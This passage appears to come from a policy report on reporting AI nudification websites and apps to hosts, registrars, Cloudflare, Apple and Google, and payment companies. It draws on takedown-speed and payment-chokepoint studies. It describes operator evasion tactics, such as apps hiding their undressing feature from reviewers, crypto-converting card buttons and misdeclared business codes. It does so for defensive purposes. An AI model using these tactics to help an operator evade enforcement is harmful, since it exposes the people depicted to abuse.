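One operator may run several domains, so a reporter who treats each domain as a separate business will send too many notices and achieve too little with each. Among the 28 sites it examined most closely, ISD identified groups of related sites mainly by matching favicons, the small icons in a browser tab. It also found five groups that shared an IP address and five matches between contact emails, and it used the terms of service to confirm common ownership in three cases. One operator ran two similar sites and three promotional accounts aimed at people of different genders or sexual orientations. ISD suggests that operators keep several domains partly to protect themselves against takedowns.

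Some of these signs are better evidence of common ownership than others. Ten domains shared one IP address at Vercel, but Vercel serves many unrelated customers from the same addresses. Another nine shared both an address and an icon, which is much less likely to be a coincidence. Bellingcat's *Behind a Secretive Global Network of Non-Consensual Deepfake Pornography* (2024) makes the same distinction. It traced some domains to servers shared with thousands of unrelated sites, which is weak evidence of who owns them, and others to dedicated servers with only a small number of domains. One dedicated server held 35 related names, most of them for nudification services.

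If one customer rents a dedicated server, a single notice to the host can cover every site on it. Providers can also find links that outsiders can't see, because they hold account and payment records. When handling copyright complaints in late 2025, Cloudflare looked for signs connecting the reported accounts to others and automatically closed the storage service of 59,843 related accounts. A notice about a nudification site could ask for the same check, particularly when the public record hides the owner.

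The site's terms may name a company. ISD identified 14 companies behind the sites, and none was registered solely in a country with transparent ownership rules. One of the busiest sites had registrations in England and Belize, and its terms specified Estonian law. It used one company to collect the money and another to provide the service. A host or registrar can ask its customer to explain such an arrangement, and British police can use an English company number to begin an investigation.

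### How quickly other harmful sites come down

Nobody appears to have published data on how long hosts and registrars take to act on notices about nudification services. The best evidence on what makes them act comes from studies of other harmful websites, starting with Moore and Clayton's 2008 comparison of several kinds of site.

| Type of site | Who sought removal | Sites | Mean time online | Median |
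|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing on free web hosting, known to the company imitated | That company | 240 | 4 hours | 0 hours |
| Fake escrow agents | Volunteers | 696 | 9 days | 1 day |
| Recruitment of money launderers | Mostly volunteers, as a low priority | 67 | 13 days | 8 days |
| Child sexual abuse images | Hotlines and police | 2,585 | 30 days | 12 days |
| Illegal pharmacies on hijacked machines | Apparently nobody | 82 | 57 days | 59 days |

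A median of 0 hours means most of the phishing sites were gone before the researchers' first check. Child sexual abuse images, which are illegal almost everywhere, stayed online more than 150 times as long on average as the phishing sites. No law prescribed what a phishing notice should contain, and courts almost never got involved. Moore and Clayton conclude that the sender's motivation matters more than the law, the type of material or the criminals' technology.

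Moore and Clayton trace the slow removal of abuse images to the way countries had divided the work. A bank loses money while a phishing site is up, so it or its contractor writes to hosts anywhere in the world. The Internet Watch Foundation, the British hotline, contacted hosts directly only in Britain, where it expected removal within 48 hours. It passed foreign cases to police or a partner hotline, and told the researchers that it was "not permitted or authorised" to send takedown notices abroad. Police often had other priorities, such as identifying offenders. Moore and Clayton cite an industry report that found hotlines reported only 11 percent of websites to the companies hosting them.

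A comparison between such different crimes can't isolate the effect of motivation, because criminals may abandon a phishing site after a few hours. Two narrower comparisons in the same paper are more convincing. In one, phishing sites and illegal pharmacies both used networks of hijacked machines that constantly changed address, and the pharmacies lasted 14 times as long.

The other comparison involves one gang's recruitment sites. In October 2007 the gang impersonated a real investment company under seven domain names, and all seven disappeared at about noon on the same day, after 62 hours at most. The same web design returned about a week later under the name of an invented company, and those sites lasted 214 hours on average. With no real company behind the name, nobody had a business reason to complain. This is only one case, and impersonating a real company didn't always lead to quick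 removal. Most of the other impersonated companies just posted a warning on their own websites, and the fake sites in their names lasted between 10 and 30 days on average.

Newer figures fit the pattern. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which writes directly to providers and repeats its notices, had a median removal time of one day, compared with 12 days in the British data for 2007. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the Canadian one is for images and the British one is for websites.

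Cloudflare's report shows a similar gap within one company in late 2025. Cloudflare handled 89 percent of phishing reports automatically, up from 62 percent in the first half of the year, and the median automated one took less than an hour. The median for reports it didn't automate was 154 hours, more than six days, including the time it gives customers to respond. Cloudflare names only phishing and most copyright reports as automated, so complaints about nonconsensual sexual imagery are presumably in the slower group.

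### Who will keep sending notices

Nobody has the same incentive to close a nudification service that a bank has to close a site imitating its brand. A victim's most urgent concern is getting her image removed, and she often doesn't know which service made it. Closing the service would mostly benefit strangers. Moore and Clayton saw the same problem among banks, which pursued sites imitating their own brands but ignored sites recruiting people to launder the stolen money. Removing the recruitment sites would have helped every bank, so each left the job to others.

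This favours an organisation with a budget for sending notices over one that relies on each victim to send them. Such an organisation also gets better with practice. The volunteers who pursued fake escrow agents got quicker as they developed a routine and hosts came to trust them. Hosts also improve with experience, and providers took longer to respond when they were new to phishing than they did later.

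Reminders help, though they can work for false complaints too. In a 2004 experiment that Moore and Clayton describe, Dutch researchers posted a text long out of copyright with ten internet providers, then sent complaints claiming it was still protected. Seven providers removed it within three hours to three days, some only after a second message. A charity persisting with a valid complaint would have benefited in the same way. Hosts could reduce the risk of acting on false complaints by looking at the site first, which is easier with a nudification service than with a copyright claim because the evidence is usually on the front page.

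Public authorities can also sue services or seize their domains. San Francisco's lawsuit, filed in August 2024 against the operators of 16 sites, had produced two settlements by February 2026 as well as the 11 closures. David Chiu, the city attorney, told Mantzarlis that companies "adjacent to and facilitating this trade" need to do more. In June 2026 the US Department of Justice announced the seizure of two domains that distributed sexual deepfakes, the first such public action under the Take It Down Act, according to ThaiCERT's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Deepfake Non-Consensual Intimate Image Websites* (2026). A registrar must comply with a seizure order. Both domains belonged to galleries, however, and the Act is harder to use against a service that generates the images.

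### Whether infrastructure companies should judge content

The best-known case for restraint is *Cloudflare's abuse policies & approach*, published in 2022 by Cloudflare leaders Prince and Starzak. It compares security services to a telephone company, which doesn't cut off customers for saying hateful things, and to a fire department, which doesn't ask whether a homeowner is a good person. Prince and Starzak also report that after Cloudflare dropped the neo-Nazi site The Daily Stormer in 2017, and again after it dropped the forum 8chan in 2019, many more authoritarian governments asked it to drop human rights groups, often quoting its own justification. They concluded that Cloudflare should not have the power to make such decisions and that legislatures should decide what to restrict.

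Cloudflare also argues that withdrawing its services achieves little, since a site it blocks becomes reachable again when it leaves the network. This is in tension with the claim that withdrawal is too much power for one company, though each can be true of different sites. A forum with many enemies may not survive the attacks that follow the loss of protection, whereas a nudification site that nobody attacks would lose little.

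In September 2022, soon after Prince and Starzak published their argument, Cloudflare stopped protecting a forum known for harassment. According to GNET, a research network that studies extremism and technology, a Russian company then protected the forum briefly before it also withdrew under pressure. The forum moved among several providers, and its owner began building his own defences. Cloudflare's withdrawal caused him real trouble and expense but did not close the forum.

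Pressing Cloudflare to name a nudification service's host and check for related accounts is probably more useful than pressing it to stop protecting the service. Cloudflare can do both without leaving anyone open to attack, and both move the decision to a company that can delete the files.

The telephone comparison does not fit these services well either. A telephone company that tolerates offensive opinions may still cut off a line used only for fraud, and a nudification service sells a product rather than an opinion. Cloudflare already makes similar distinctions. In the second half of 2025 it took 427,125 actions, such as showing a warning page, against phishing and other technical abuse on sites for which it was neither host nor registrar. It stopped serving 1,337 domains because of child sexual abuse material. Under legal orders, mostly about copyright, it blocked 457 domains whose traffic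 it relays in Britain and 1,238 in France. It made no voluntary terminations, the category it uses for sites whose users intentionally harm others.

Cloudflare's defenders can argue that phishing is easy to recognise, whereas consent is not visible and many image editors can be misused. That is a good reason to leave general-purpose tools to regulators, but it is much less persuasive for a site that advertises undressing any woman from a photograph and asks for no proof of her consent. The risk of setting a precedent is a more serious objection, because a government could try to describe a gay dating site or a sex-education page as sexual exploitation. A rule would give that government little precedent to cite if it covered only services that advertise sexual images of real people without verified consent, and if it rested on laws such as the EU's ban and the new British offence.

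Prince and Starzak's rules partly allow for this. They wrote that Cloudflare ends security services for content that is illegal in the United States, such as child sexual abuse material and content covered by a sex-trafficking law. Since the Take It Down Act became law, a gallery of sexual deepfakes seems to meet that test, though a generator whose output is private may not.

So far, American courts haven't pushed delivery networks to do more. *Cloudflare Defeats Lawsuit Over Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery (NCII) on Facebook*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, covers a failed suit against Cloudflare by a woman whose former fiancé had posted her intimate images on fake Facebook profiles. Her case was a poor test for nudification services because Cloudflare's customer was Facebook, a general social network that could delete the images itself.

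Hosts have much less claim to neutrality. Prince and Starzak accept that Cloudflare has an obligation to restrict content on its own hosting products, and a host can remove one customer without exposing anyone else to attack. Registrars are a harder case because they hold none of the content and can't remove part of a site. But suspending the domain is proportionate when the whole site exists to undress people, and a registrar can judge that largely from the front page.

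## Reporting apps to Apple and Google

Like a website, a nudification app needs a server, but it also needs a listing in Apple's App Store or on Google Play. The store shows the app to customers, ranks it in search results, sells it advertising, delivers the download and usually collects the money. Someone reporting an app can therefore send one notice to the store, instead of writing separately to a registrar, a search engine and a payment company, as they might have to for a website. Apple and Google also inspect apps before publishing them, so they can refuse a nudification service before anyone has used it.

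### What the stores check before listing

Developers submit each app with contact details and information about its content. In some cases they must also send documents, such as authorisation for celebrity images in their marketing, according to Apple's *App Review*. A reviewer can check pictures the developer supplies but not the photographs customers will upload later, so the reviewer has to judge the app by its description and by trying it.

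Google's policy bans apps "that claim to undress people or see through clothing", even as a prank. It also bans sexually suggestive poses by nude or minimally clothed people. For most of 2026, Apple's policy was vaguer, banning "overtly sexual or pornographic material". The Tech Transparency Project's *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores* quotes both policies. The project is the research arm of Campaign for Accountability, a nonprofit, according to Bloomberg Government's *Apple, Google Offer ‘Nudify’ Apps Despite Policies Against Them* (2026). Most of the evidence on how the stores handle reports comes from the project's tests of apps from both stores in January, April and October 2026.

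Few of the tested apps claimed to undress anyone. Most called themselves photo editors, video makers or face-swappers, as did the 155 face-swap apps that Daffalla and colleagues examined. A reviewer who reads only the descriptions will approve these apps, but one who tests them by requesting a nude picture may reject them. In January, one dress-up app blurred its result and warned that it had detected adult content, then offered a button to view it. A brief test by the store would have found the nudity too.

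Age ratings are weaker still, because both stores rely on what developers declare about their own apps. Google told the Tech Transparency Project that the International Age Rating Coalition, not Google, sets the ratings on Google Play. In April the project's *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps* found 31 nudification apps rated suitable for minors. A false rating is easy to prove, so a notice should mention it alongside the undressing feature. It shouldn't be the only complaint, because some developers responded to the January report by raising the age rating, which doesn't protect the people whose photos are altered.

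### What a store can do about a report

| Store's action | What it stops | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Make the developer change the app | The reported feature, if the change works | The app, its customers and the developer's account |
| Block a search term | Discovery through that term | The listing, which other searches and links still reach |
| Remove the listing | New downloads from that store | Installed copies, the other store's version and the developer's other apps |
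| Terminate the developer's account | Every listing under that account | Installed copies and any other accounts the operator has |

Apple often begins by asking for a change. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks companies' policies, reports that under Apple's June guidelines, Apple notifies the developer, the developer responds with a plan, and Apple may remove the app until the developer shows that it complies. This process suits an ordinary photo editor with a poor content filter, but it is lenient toward an app built for undressing people, because the developer can promise a better filter and keep selling in the meantime.

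On 16 October Apple revised its guidelines again, changing two that matter for a notice. *Apple's App Store rules now require apps to remove AI intimate imagery* (Rijo, 2026) compares the changes with Apple's own summary of them. Guideline 1.2, on apps whose users create or share content, now names nonconsensual intimate imagery and AI content creation apps. Such apps need a filter, a way to report offensive material, a way to block abusive users, and published contact information. *New App Store Rules Target AI Deepfakes and Nudify Apps* (MacRumors, 2026) suggests that the change could be aimed at apps like Grok.

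The other is a new guideline, 2.5.19, on apps that conceal a function during review and switch it on after approval. The penalty is removal from the store and possibly expulsion from Apple's developer programme, according to Rechsteiner (2026), in *Apple verschärft App-Store-Regeln gegen Nudify-Apps und KI-Deepfakes*. It therefore makes sense to put any evidence of concealment first in a notice to Apple, since a weak filter alone may only lead Apple to ask the developer for a plan.

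A notice to Apple should quote its guidelines rather than its news post. In the post, Apple wrote that apps must "proactively prevent and remove" the imagery. Under the softer wording of the guideline, developers who ignore a notice "may be considered" in violation of Apple's code of conduct. The requirement to publish contact details is less open to interpretation, and a bounced email is a breach that a store employee can quickly confirm. Emails from the Tech Transparency Project to two developers bounced in April, and emails to two more bounced in October.

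Apple presented the revision as a clarification, writing that nudification apps have "long been prohibited". If so, the 47 apps that the testers found in its store in January were already breaking its rules, and Apple was not enforcing them. Stricter wording may still help by making expulsion easier to justify. Rijo reports that Apple terminated 193,000 developer accounts last year, but that total covers every kind of violation and doesn't show how often Apple expels the developers of nudification apps.

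Apple also announced that it will block alternative distribution, meaning installation on Apple devices from outside the App Store, for apps that facilitate human trafficking or child exploitation. The developer of an ordinary nudification app may therefore still be free to offer it elsewhere after Apple removes it from the App Store.

### Copies already on phones

In the Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify* (2026), nudification apps that testers had installed on phones set up for a teenager kept working after Apple and Google removed them from sale. An installed app usually sends the photograph to the operator's server, which returns the altered image, so the app can work without the store as long as the server is running.

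A developer's fix can therefore protect people better than removal from the store, because a filter added on the server applies to every installed copy at once, while deleting the listing leaves existing customers with the unfiltered version. That is a reason to accept a fix from the developer of a general photo editor, provided that someone tests it. An operator whose business is undressing people has no wish to fix the app, so a store removal needs to be accompanied by a notice to the app's host or to the company that supplies its image model.

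The person reporting can ask the store to act on copies already installed as well as delist the app. Google has the technical means to do this, since its Play Protect scanner can disable harmful apps on Android phones.

### The checks of 2026

ISD's survey of nudification websites also covered the app stores, which it searched in March and again in June. San Francisco's city attorney wrote to Apple and Google in July.

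| Date in 2026 | Who checked, and how | What they found | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Tech Transparency Project: store searches and a list from the broadcaster CNBC | 55 apps on Google Play, 47 on Apple's store | Google removed 31; Apple removed 28 by its own count |
| March | ISD: store searches | Nudification apps in the stores | ISD searched again in June |
| April | Tech Transparency Project: top ten results for seven search terms | 20 of 49 apps on Google Play, 18 of 46 on Apple's store | Apple removed 15; Google removed seven |
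| June | ISD: the March searches again | None | No further check by ISD |
| July | San Francisco's city attorney | 13 listings | Letters to Apple and Google |
| October | Tech Transparency Project: top 15 results for 14 terms, using accounts for a 13-year-old | 135 apps across both stores | Google suspended apps and restricted search terms; Apple revised its guidelines |

In January the testers uploaded AI-made pictures of clothed women and asked the apps to undress them or, with face-swap apps, to put the woman's face on a nude body. They used only free features, and counted some apps based on the sexual templates they displayed. Thirty-eight of the apps were in both stores, so the 102 listings represented 64 different apps.

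Both companies asked for the list and declined to comment to the Tech Transparency Project. Apple told CNBC that it had removed 28 apps and warned the developers of others, though the testers could confirm only 27 removals. Google said that it had suspended several apps, and hours later it had removed 31. By those figures, Apple removed about 60 percent of the listings and Google 56 percent. The project didn't publish the date of each notice and removal, so nobody can calculate how long removals took or the compliance rate for a fixed period.

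The removal figures also leave out apps that changed. When the testers went back in the spring, three of the apps from January no longer produced a nude image of the woman but still put her in a bikini. Other developers responded to the notice themselves. The Polish company behind the dress-up app agreed that it "should not behave in this way" and said it had released a corrected Android version the same day, while the iPhone version needed more time. Another app blocked a request for a topless video on an iPhone but produced the video on Android. The iPhone and Android versions of an app therefore need separate tests and separate notices.

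Some of the remaining apps may never come down, because the testers and the stores disagree about what breaks the rules. The Tech Transparency Project treats bikini images as a violation of Google's policy against degrading or objectifying people. A companion-app company replied that "swimwear is not sexual content under any standard definition". The lawyer for a face-swap app with bikini and magazine-cover templates said Google had investigated the app after the January report and found it fully compliant. An image of a classmate in underwear can humiliate her too, but a notice is much stronger if it shows nudity.

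The April check was about how people find these apps. Around 40 percent of the top search results in each store were apps that could render a woman nude or scantily clad. In three of the Apple searches, the first result was an advertisement for such an app. Google showed a row of sponsored apps, one of which offered to undress "a photo of a real person". As the testers typed, Apple's search box suggested terms that led to nine more nudification apps, and Google's suggestions led to two.

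Apple declined to comment on the April findings. Google said it had suspended many of the apps and was continuing enforcement; the testers had counted seven removals at that point. The testers later updated Apple's total but not Google's, which may explain part of the gap between Apple's 15 removals and Google's seven. The 18 and 20 apps in the main results are not reliable denominators for these numbers, because the list sent to the companies may have included apps from advertisements and suggested searches.

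App stores may be willing to do little about a very large app. In January, three US senators and a coalition of advocacy groups asked Apple and Google to remove X and the separate Grok app, but the companies kept them. By April, the Grok app blocked the testers' attempts to undress women, so they left it out of their count. A smaller app that used Grok to make images still produced a topless woman, so the safeguards in xAI's own app evidently didn't cover every app built on its model. The smaller app's developer said he "had no idea" that Grok could do this, tightened his settings and raised the age rating.

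ISD's searches in June may have found nothing either because the stores had removed the apps or because they had stopped showing them for those searches. By October both stores blocked the terms "nudify", "undress", "deepnude" and "deepfake", but the testers still reached 135 apps with other words. Blocking a term is still worthwhile because it stops a curious teenager who types it.

San Francisco's July letters may carry more legal weight than a private complaint, because evidence from a public authority could start the 30-day period that California's AB 621 gives suppliers.

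In October the testers created four accounts for a 13-year-old boy in the United States, two with each company. One account in each pair had parental controls that limited him to apps rated for his age and required a parent to approve downloads. Each of the four accounts could download dozens of nudification apps, mainly because developers had declared the apps suitable for children. Both companies also showed the accounts ads for such apps.

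Apple replied that it bans these apps and removes developers who add the feature after review. Google said it had suspended the violating apps and restricted related searches. Apple published its new guidelines three days after the Tech Transparency Project asked it for comment. The timing suggests the inquiry had some effect, although Apple may already have been drafting the changes.

All the removals that the project counted followed a list from an organised group, and in January and April a news outlet was also involved. A victim's report to an app store may not work as well as those lists did, since in Li and colleagues' audit of X, 25 ordinary reports under the nudity policy had no effect. Nobody appears to have run a similar audit of the stores' own reporting forms.

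### Why the counts are not a trend

The testers looked harder each time, so the counts of 64 apps in January and 135 in October are not directly comparable. In April they examined at most 70 results per store. In October, allowing for the blocked terms, they could examine up to 135 results on Apple's store and 150 on Google Play for each account. They also added ordinary search phrases such as "AI photo editor" and "AI video generator". January's count had included apps from CNBC's list as well as search results, and apps that could only undress people down to a bikini. The October report describes its apps as able to strip people or put them in sexually explicit videos.

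According to the analytics company AppMagic, January's apps had 705 million downloads and April's had 483 million. Lifetime downloads of the same apps cannot fall, so the two totals must cover different sets of apps.

Together, the apps on the October list had 5.5 billion downloads and $3.9 billion in revenue, compared with revenue of $117 million in January and $122 million in April. They had earned an average of about $29 million each, compared with less than $2 million in January. Nine months of growth is unlikely to explain this sixteenfold difference. The broader searches probably brought in popular photo and video editors that can also undress people.

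AppMagic's $3.9 billion figure counts everything the apps have earned, including money from customers who only wanted to retouch ordinary photos, so it overstates the size of the nudification trade. It is still serious evidence that widely used apps lacked a basic safeguard. A regulator who treated the full amount as income from abuse might pursue the wrong developers.

The spring retest of January's apps is better evidence of change because it compared the same apps before and after a notice, but it covered only a few of them. Future surveys could count apps that advertise undressing separately from those that merely permit it.

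### Apps that conceal what they do

On 2 November the magazine WIRED reported on a network of apps that looked like pet-photo editors, language tutors and workout coaches. *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026) describes how they worked. Each app contacted a server that determined whether it showed a deepfake generator. A person who installed the app in the usual way saw only an ordinary app. One way to reach the generator was apparently to arrive through a sexually explicit advertisement on Meta's platforms.

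Gangwar's figure of more than 400 apps and websites available in the two stores overstates how many a customer could have found at once. It comes from AI Forensics, a nonprofit research group that traced 444 related app records from website settings and advertisements. Only 27 of the apps were on Google Play and 21 on Apple's store on 11 September 2026, according to 林 (2026), in *日常AI工具暗藏性深偽功能 研究揭廣告與商店審核漏洞*, a Taiwanese news report. The other records may be of apps that the stores had removed, that the developers had withdrawn or that never went on sale, so they can't serve as a count of successful takedowns.

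Apple replied that "these apps complied with our rules when we reviewed them" and that the developers had later replaced the website from which each app loaded its content. Review before listing is limited because an app may do little more than display a web page, and reviewers have no control over what that page shows after they approve the app.

Apple removed 19 apps after WIRED gave it the web domains involved. AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network hiding sexually abusive* (2026) also reports this figure. Google had already removed most of the related apps when WIRED contacted it, and it did not comment. The domains made the notice to Apple unusually effective because Apple could search for every app that used them, without needing a separate complaint about each. A notice about an app should therefore name any website that the app loads or that its privacy policy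 links to.

A report to an app store should record how the reporter reached the app, because a store employee who downloads it from its normal listing may see only a pet-photo editor and reject a truthful complaint. A screen recording that begins with the advertisement is much better evidence than a screenshot of the final page. Any test picture should show an invented adult, as the Tech Transparency Project's did.

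Concealment explains only part of the stores' failure. The Tech Transparency Project's testers found most of their apps by searching the stores, and several produced nudity on the first free attempt. Some developers may have added the feature after approval, but the stores could have found it by downloading the apps again. Apple's new guideline gives it stronger grounds for expelling developers who deceive reviewers, but it won't help Apple find apps that make no attempt to hide what they do.

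### What the stores earn from these apps

Apple and Google take up to 30 percent of payments made inside apps, such as subscriptions, and sell the advertisements that appear beside search results. The Tech Transparency Project suggests this income may be why they have been less than vigilant. In April it asked both companies what they do with money from apps that break their rules, and neither answered.

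The commission looks too small to be the main explanation. If AppMagic's figures are what customers paid, 30 percent of January's $117 million is about $35 million, split between two companies over the lifetimes of the apps. Apple alone has annual sales of more than $400 billion. The companies also quickly removed more than half of the listings in January, which would be hard to reconcile with a deliberate policy of protecting that income. Either company would probably pay more than its share to avoid the press coverage.

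The incentive is stronger for popular general-purpose apps. The same calculation for October's list gives at most about $1.2 billion in commission, perhaps nearly all of it from harmless use. A store that removes a successful photo editor loses that income and angers its customers, so it has reason to prefer a warning. The three apps that stayed on Google Play and changed after January had each passed five million downloads. Their popularity may have helped, but they had also stopped making nudes, which would have been reason enough to keep them.

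What the stores save by not checking apps probably matters more than what they earn from them. Testing every AI image app with a request for nudity, and repeating the test after each change, would take staff time and bring in no revenue. Advertising is harder to excuse, because the store accepts payment to show a particular app in response to a particular search. In 2024 the technology news site 404 Media reported that Google showed promoted results for searches such as "undress apps". Two years later the testers found sponsored nudification apps in both stores.

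Apple and Google could remove much of the doubt by giving the commission and advertising income from any app they expel for nudification to its customers or to charities that support victims. They could also publish how long each reported app stayed in the store and how much it had earned. Outsiders could then check whether the stores are slower to act against the apps that earn them the most.

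## Reporting a service to payment companies

An app's customers usually pay through the app store, but a website has to arrange its own way of taking payments. Without one, the site can still offer blurred samples, but it earns nothing to cover its computing and promotion. A notice to a payment company therefore threatens the operator's income, though the site may stay online after the company drops it.

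### How a card payment reaches the operator

A card payment passes through several companies, and a complainant usually sees only one or two of them. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, studied sellers of counterfeit drugs and pirated software and described the steps:

1. The customer enters a card number, and the site sends it with the price to the operator's bank, called the acquiring bank. A payment processor often provides the connection.
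2. The acquiring bank asks the customer's bank for approval through a card network such as Visa or Mastercard.
3. If the customer's bank approves, it reserves the money.
4. About a day later, the customer's bank transfers the money to the acquiring bank, which credits the operator's merchant account after deducting fees.

A small seller may not have this kind of bank account. It can instead sign up with a payment service provider, which takes payments for many sellers under its own contract with a bank.

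| Company | What it knows | What it can do after a complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Payment processor or service provider | The operator's details and website | Close the operator's account |
| Acquiring bank | The type of business the operator declared | Close the merchant account and keep money back to cover losses |
| Card network | Which bank received the payment | Tell that bank to act, fine it or, in the last resort, exclude it |
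| Customer's bank | The seller's name, bank, country and declared type of business | Refuse payments to that seller or that bank |

The acquiring bank has the most to lose because it has to refund customers who dispute a payment if the seller has disappeared. Banks therefore charge risky sellers more. In 2012, an ordinary shop might pay under 2 percent of its sales, while a high-risk seller could pay 10 percent or more. Banks also commonly held back a tenth of a high-risk seller's revenue for 90 to 180 days. With a 180-day hold, an operator taking $100,000 a month by card would have about $60,000 held back at any time, and could lose all of it after a complaint of criminal activity.

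Card networks can trace payments that outsiders can't. Brand owners who found a site selling counterfeit goods would buy something from it and send the network evidence of the purchase. The network then identified the seller's acquiring bank and told it to deal with the seller or face fines. There appears to be no equivalent channel for people whose photographs end up on a nudification site.

A victim is rarely a customer of the site, so she usually has no card statement showing who took the money. Her notice can still give the address of the payment page, any other address the checkout leads to, and the company named in the terms of service. It should put screenshots of the payment options next to screenshots of the undressing offer, because the operator's bank may believe the site sells photo editing. Buying credits would reveal the seller's name without anyone uploading a photograph. But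 the purchase gives the operator money, so a charity should take legal advice first or leave it to the police.

### What the payment pages show

ISD scanned its 181 nudification sites for the names, logos and code of payment companies.

| Payment company or method | Sites | Share of the 181 |
|---|---|---|
| Square | 39 | 22% |
| Stripe | 27 | 15% |
| Cryptocurrency | 24 | 13% |
| PayPal | 20 | 11% |
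| Visa | 19 | 10% |
| Mastercard | 14 | 8% |
| SecuPay | 2 | 1% |
| CCBill | 1 | 1% |

The rows overlap, because one site can name several companies. They also don't show which companies handle the money, because ISD did not check whether the sites could take payments through the companies they named. ISD found no evidence that those companies knew about the sites. For Stripe, 25 of the 27 detections were mentions of the name and two were pieces of Stripe code, which are better evidence of a working connection. The figure for Square may be too high, because image tools often offer "square" pictures and a scan for the name could count them.

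A card company's logo can reassure customers even if the service has no account for taking card payments. A complainant can still report the logo, since the card company could object to the misuse of its trademark. Moore and Clayton's comparison of phishing sites suggests that a company is more willing to pursue a site that exploits the company's own name.

ISD's closer study of 28 busy sites found that the logos were misleading because some "pay by card" buttons led to a company that charged the customer's card and paid the operator in cryptocurrency. The customer saw a familiar checkout screen, but the operator did not need a merchant account. A conventional bank might check such a payment only incidentally, and would see a transaction with a cryptocurrency company.

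Other sites took cryptocurrency directly. The automated scan found wallet addresses, which work like account numbers, on 20 of the 24 sites that mentioned cryptocurrency. ISD thinks the true number of sites accepting it is higher, because some processors create a new address for each payment. At least four of the 28 sites also accepted Stars, a currency that Telegram users can buy through Apple's and Google's app stores. Apple and Google see the purchase of Stars but not what the customer later spends them on, so a notice about such a payment should go first to Telegram.

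One site with more than a million estimated visitors a month accepted 12 cryptocurrencies. It also recruited people to collect customers' money through the recruits' own accounts on payment apps. Those apps can close the accounts, but a notice about one collector leaves the other collectors' accounts open. Some people who make sexual deepfakes sell access through creator-subscription platforms such as Patreon. These sellers are easier to report because one company controls both the sales page and the payments.

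### How much the services earn

In 2025, Lakatos and Mantzarlis produced what they believed was the first estimate of the turnover of nudification websites. Ding and colleagues give the figure as more than $36 million a year. Lakatos and Mantzarlis reviewed 85 sites by hand and collected more data about them from several outside platforms. They did not have the operators' accounts, so the figure is an outside estimate of sales, not profit.

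The estimate is plausible given prices and traffic. ISD found that credit bundles started at $9.99. At that price, $36 million a year would require about 300,000 purchases a month. The sites on ISD's 2026 list had about 40 million unique visitors a month, so roughly one visitor in 130 would have to buy. This is only a rough check, because the two lists cover different sites and years.

A few large services may earn a substantial part of the total, judging by one site's claims. It advertised that it had paid more than $2.6 million in commissions to people who brought in customers, at up to 40 percent of what those customers spent. If that is true, the customers spent at least $6.5 million. The site had reason to exaggerate, since it was trying to recruit more promoters.

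Payment companies have little to gain from keeping this business. Even if all $36 million passed through companies charging a high-risk rate of 10 percent, their combined fees would be $3.6 million a year. Finding the sites is a bigger burden for them than losing the fees would be, so a notice that identifies the site, the checkout page and the seller's name saves them much of that work.

### What happened when spammers lost their banks

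Most of the evidence that payment is a chokepoint comes from studies of shops that advertised through spam. For *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues collected almost a billion web links from spam between August and October 2010. They traced the links to shops selling drugs, replica luxury goods and pirated software, placed more than 100 orders, and learned which bank had received the money for 76 of them.

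Levchenko and colleagues found only 13 banks when they ordered spam-advertised goods. If shops in the same sales programme used the same bank, three of the 13 handled payments for more than 95 percent of those goods. Registrars were concentrated too, with one registering almost 40 percent of the advertised domains. But a spammer could buy a new domain for under a dollar and rent a server that resisted complaints from about $30 a month. The researchers could not find anyone offering a working merchant account in less than five days. Over another four months of orders, several programmes changed banks, but only one new bank appeared.

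McCoy and colleagues then studied what happened when brand owners began to complain. Over two years they placed 429 successful orders with 40 sales programmes, 25 for drugs and 15 for software, and recorded which account took each payment. They also obtained data on about 170 complaints. In all but a handful of cases, the account disappeared within 30 days of the complaint.

The next table shows what they found when they ordered again from a programme after one of its accounts had gone out of use.

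| Result of later orders | Software, no complaint (44 accounts) | Software, complaint (16) | Drugs, no complaint (141) | Drugs, complaint (32) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment went to the same bank | 41% | 13% | 35% | 9% |
| Payment went to a different bank | 41% | 50% | 47% | 78% |
| No later order succeeded | 18% | 38% | 18% | 13% |

Complaints rarely stopped the drug sellers. Most moved to another bank, and they were no more likely to stop taking orders than sellers whose accounts had ended without a complaint. But a seller that moved could forfeit the money its old bank had held back, which in many cases exceeded $1 million.

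Software sellers fared worse than drug sellers. Later orders failed for six of the 16 software accounts that had received complaints. The numbers are small, but messages among the sellers support the finding. One programme told its promoters that it was closing while it looked for a new bank, and a forum member wrote that all the software programmes had closed. McCoy and colleagues attribute the difference to persistence. A software manufacturer had complained about every programme and then about each new account, so a bank could expect trouble from any of these customers, while the complaints about drugs were less thorough.

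Two programmes that sold software kept their payment accounts by withdrawing the complaining manufacturer's products. They went on selling other companies' software, which only the brand owners could complain about. A nudification service can't keep its account this way if the complaint is about the service itself. Now that the EU ban is in effect and Britain has created its new offence, a complainant can argue that the sale is unlawful whoever appears in the picture.

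Some drug sellers tried to keep investigators out by demanding identity documents from new customers. One promoter complained that only about 10 percent of his orders were going through as a result. Other sellers misdescribed their business to the bank. The share of drug purchases carrying a wrong business code rose from just over 10 percent at the start of the study to nearly 70 percent in the last two months. Misdescribing a business is a serious breach in itself, so a bank can close the account without deciding whether the goods are lawful. This is another reason for a notice to show exactly what a nudification site sells.

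### Whether cryptocurrency weakens the chokepoint

Some spam sellers who lost their card accounts turned to PayPal, bank transfers and Bitcoin, apparently without success. Card networks had carried more than 95 percent of the revenue of a large online pharmacy examined in an earlier study. In 2012, customers would have had to learn how to obtain Bitcoin before they could spend it. A nudification customer can skip that step by using a card button that converts the payment to cryptocurrency, so Bitcoin's failure in 2012 is weak evidence about whether cryptocurrency could replace card payments now.

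The conversion company takes over much of the acquiring bank's role. It has to accept the operator's business, and it needs its own access to card payments, which complaints can also threaten. Whether it is a chokepoint depends on how many such companies will serve nudification sites and how quickly an operator can switch between them. Lakatos and Mantzarlis found some sites accepting cards through Coinbase, PayPal, Mercuryo or Telegram, either directly or through an intermediary. Such a short list suggests that the payments are concentrated among a few companies, but it doesn't show what share each one handles.

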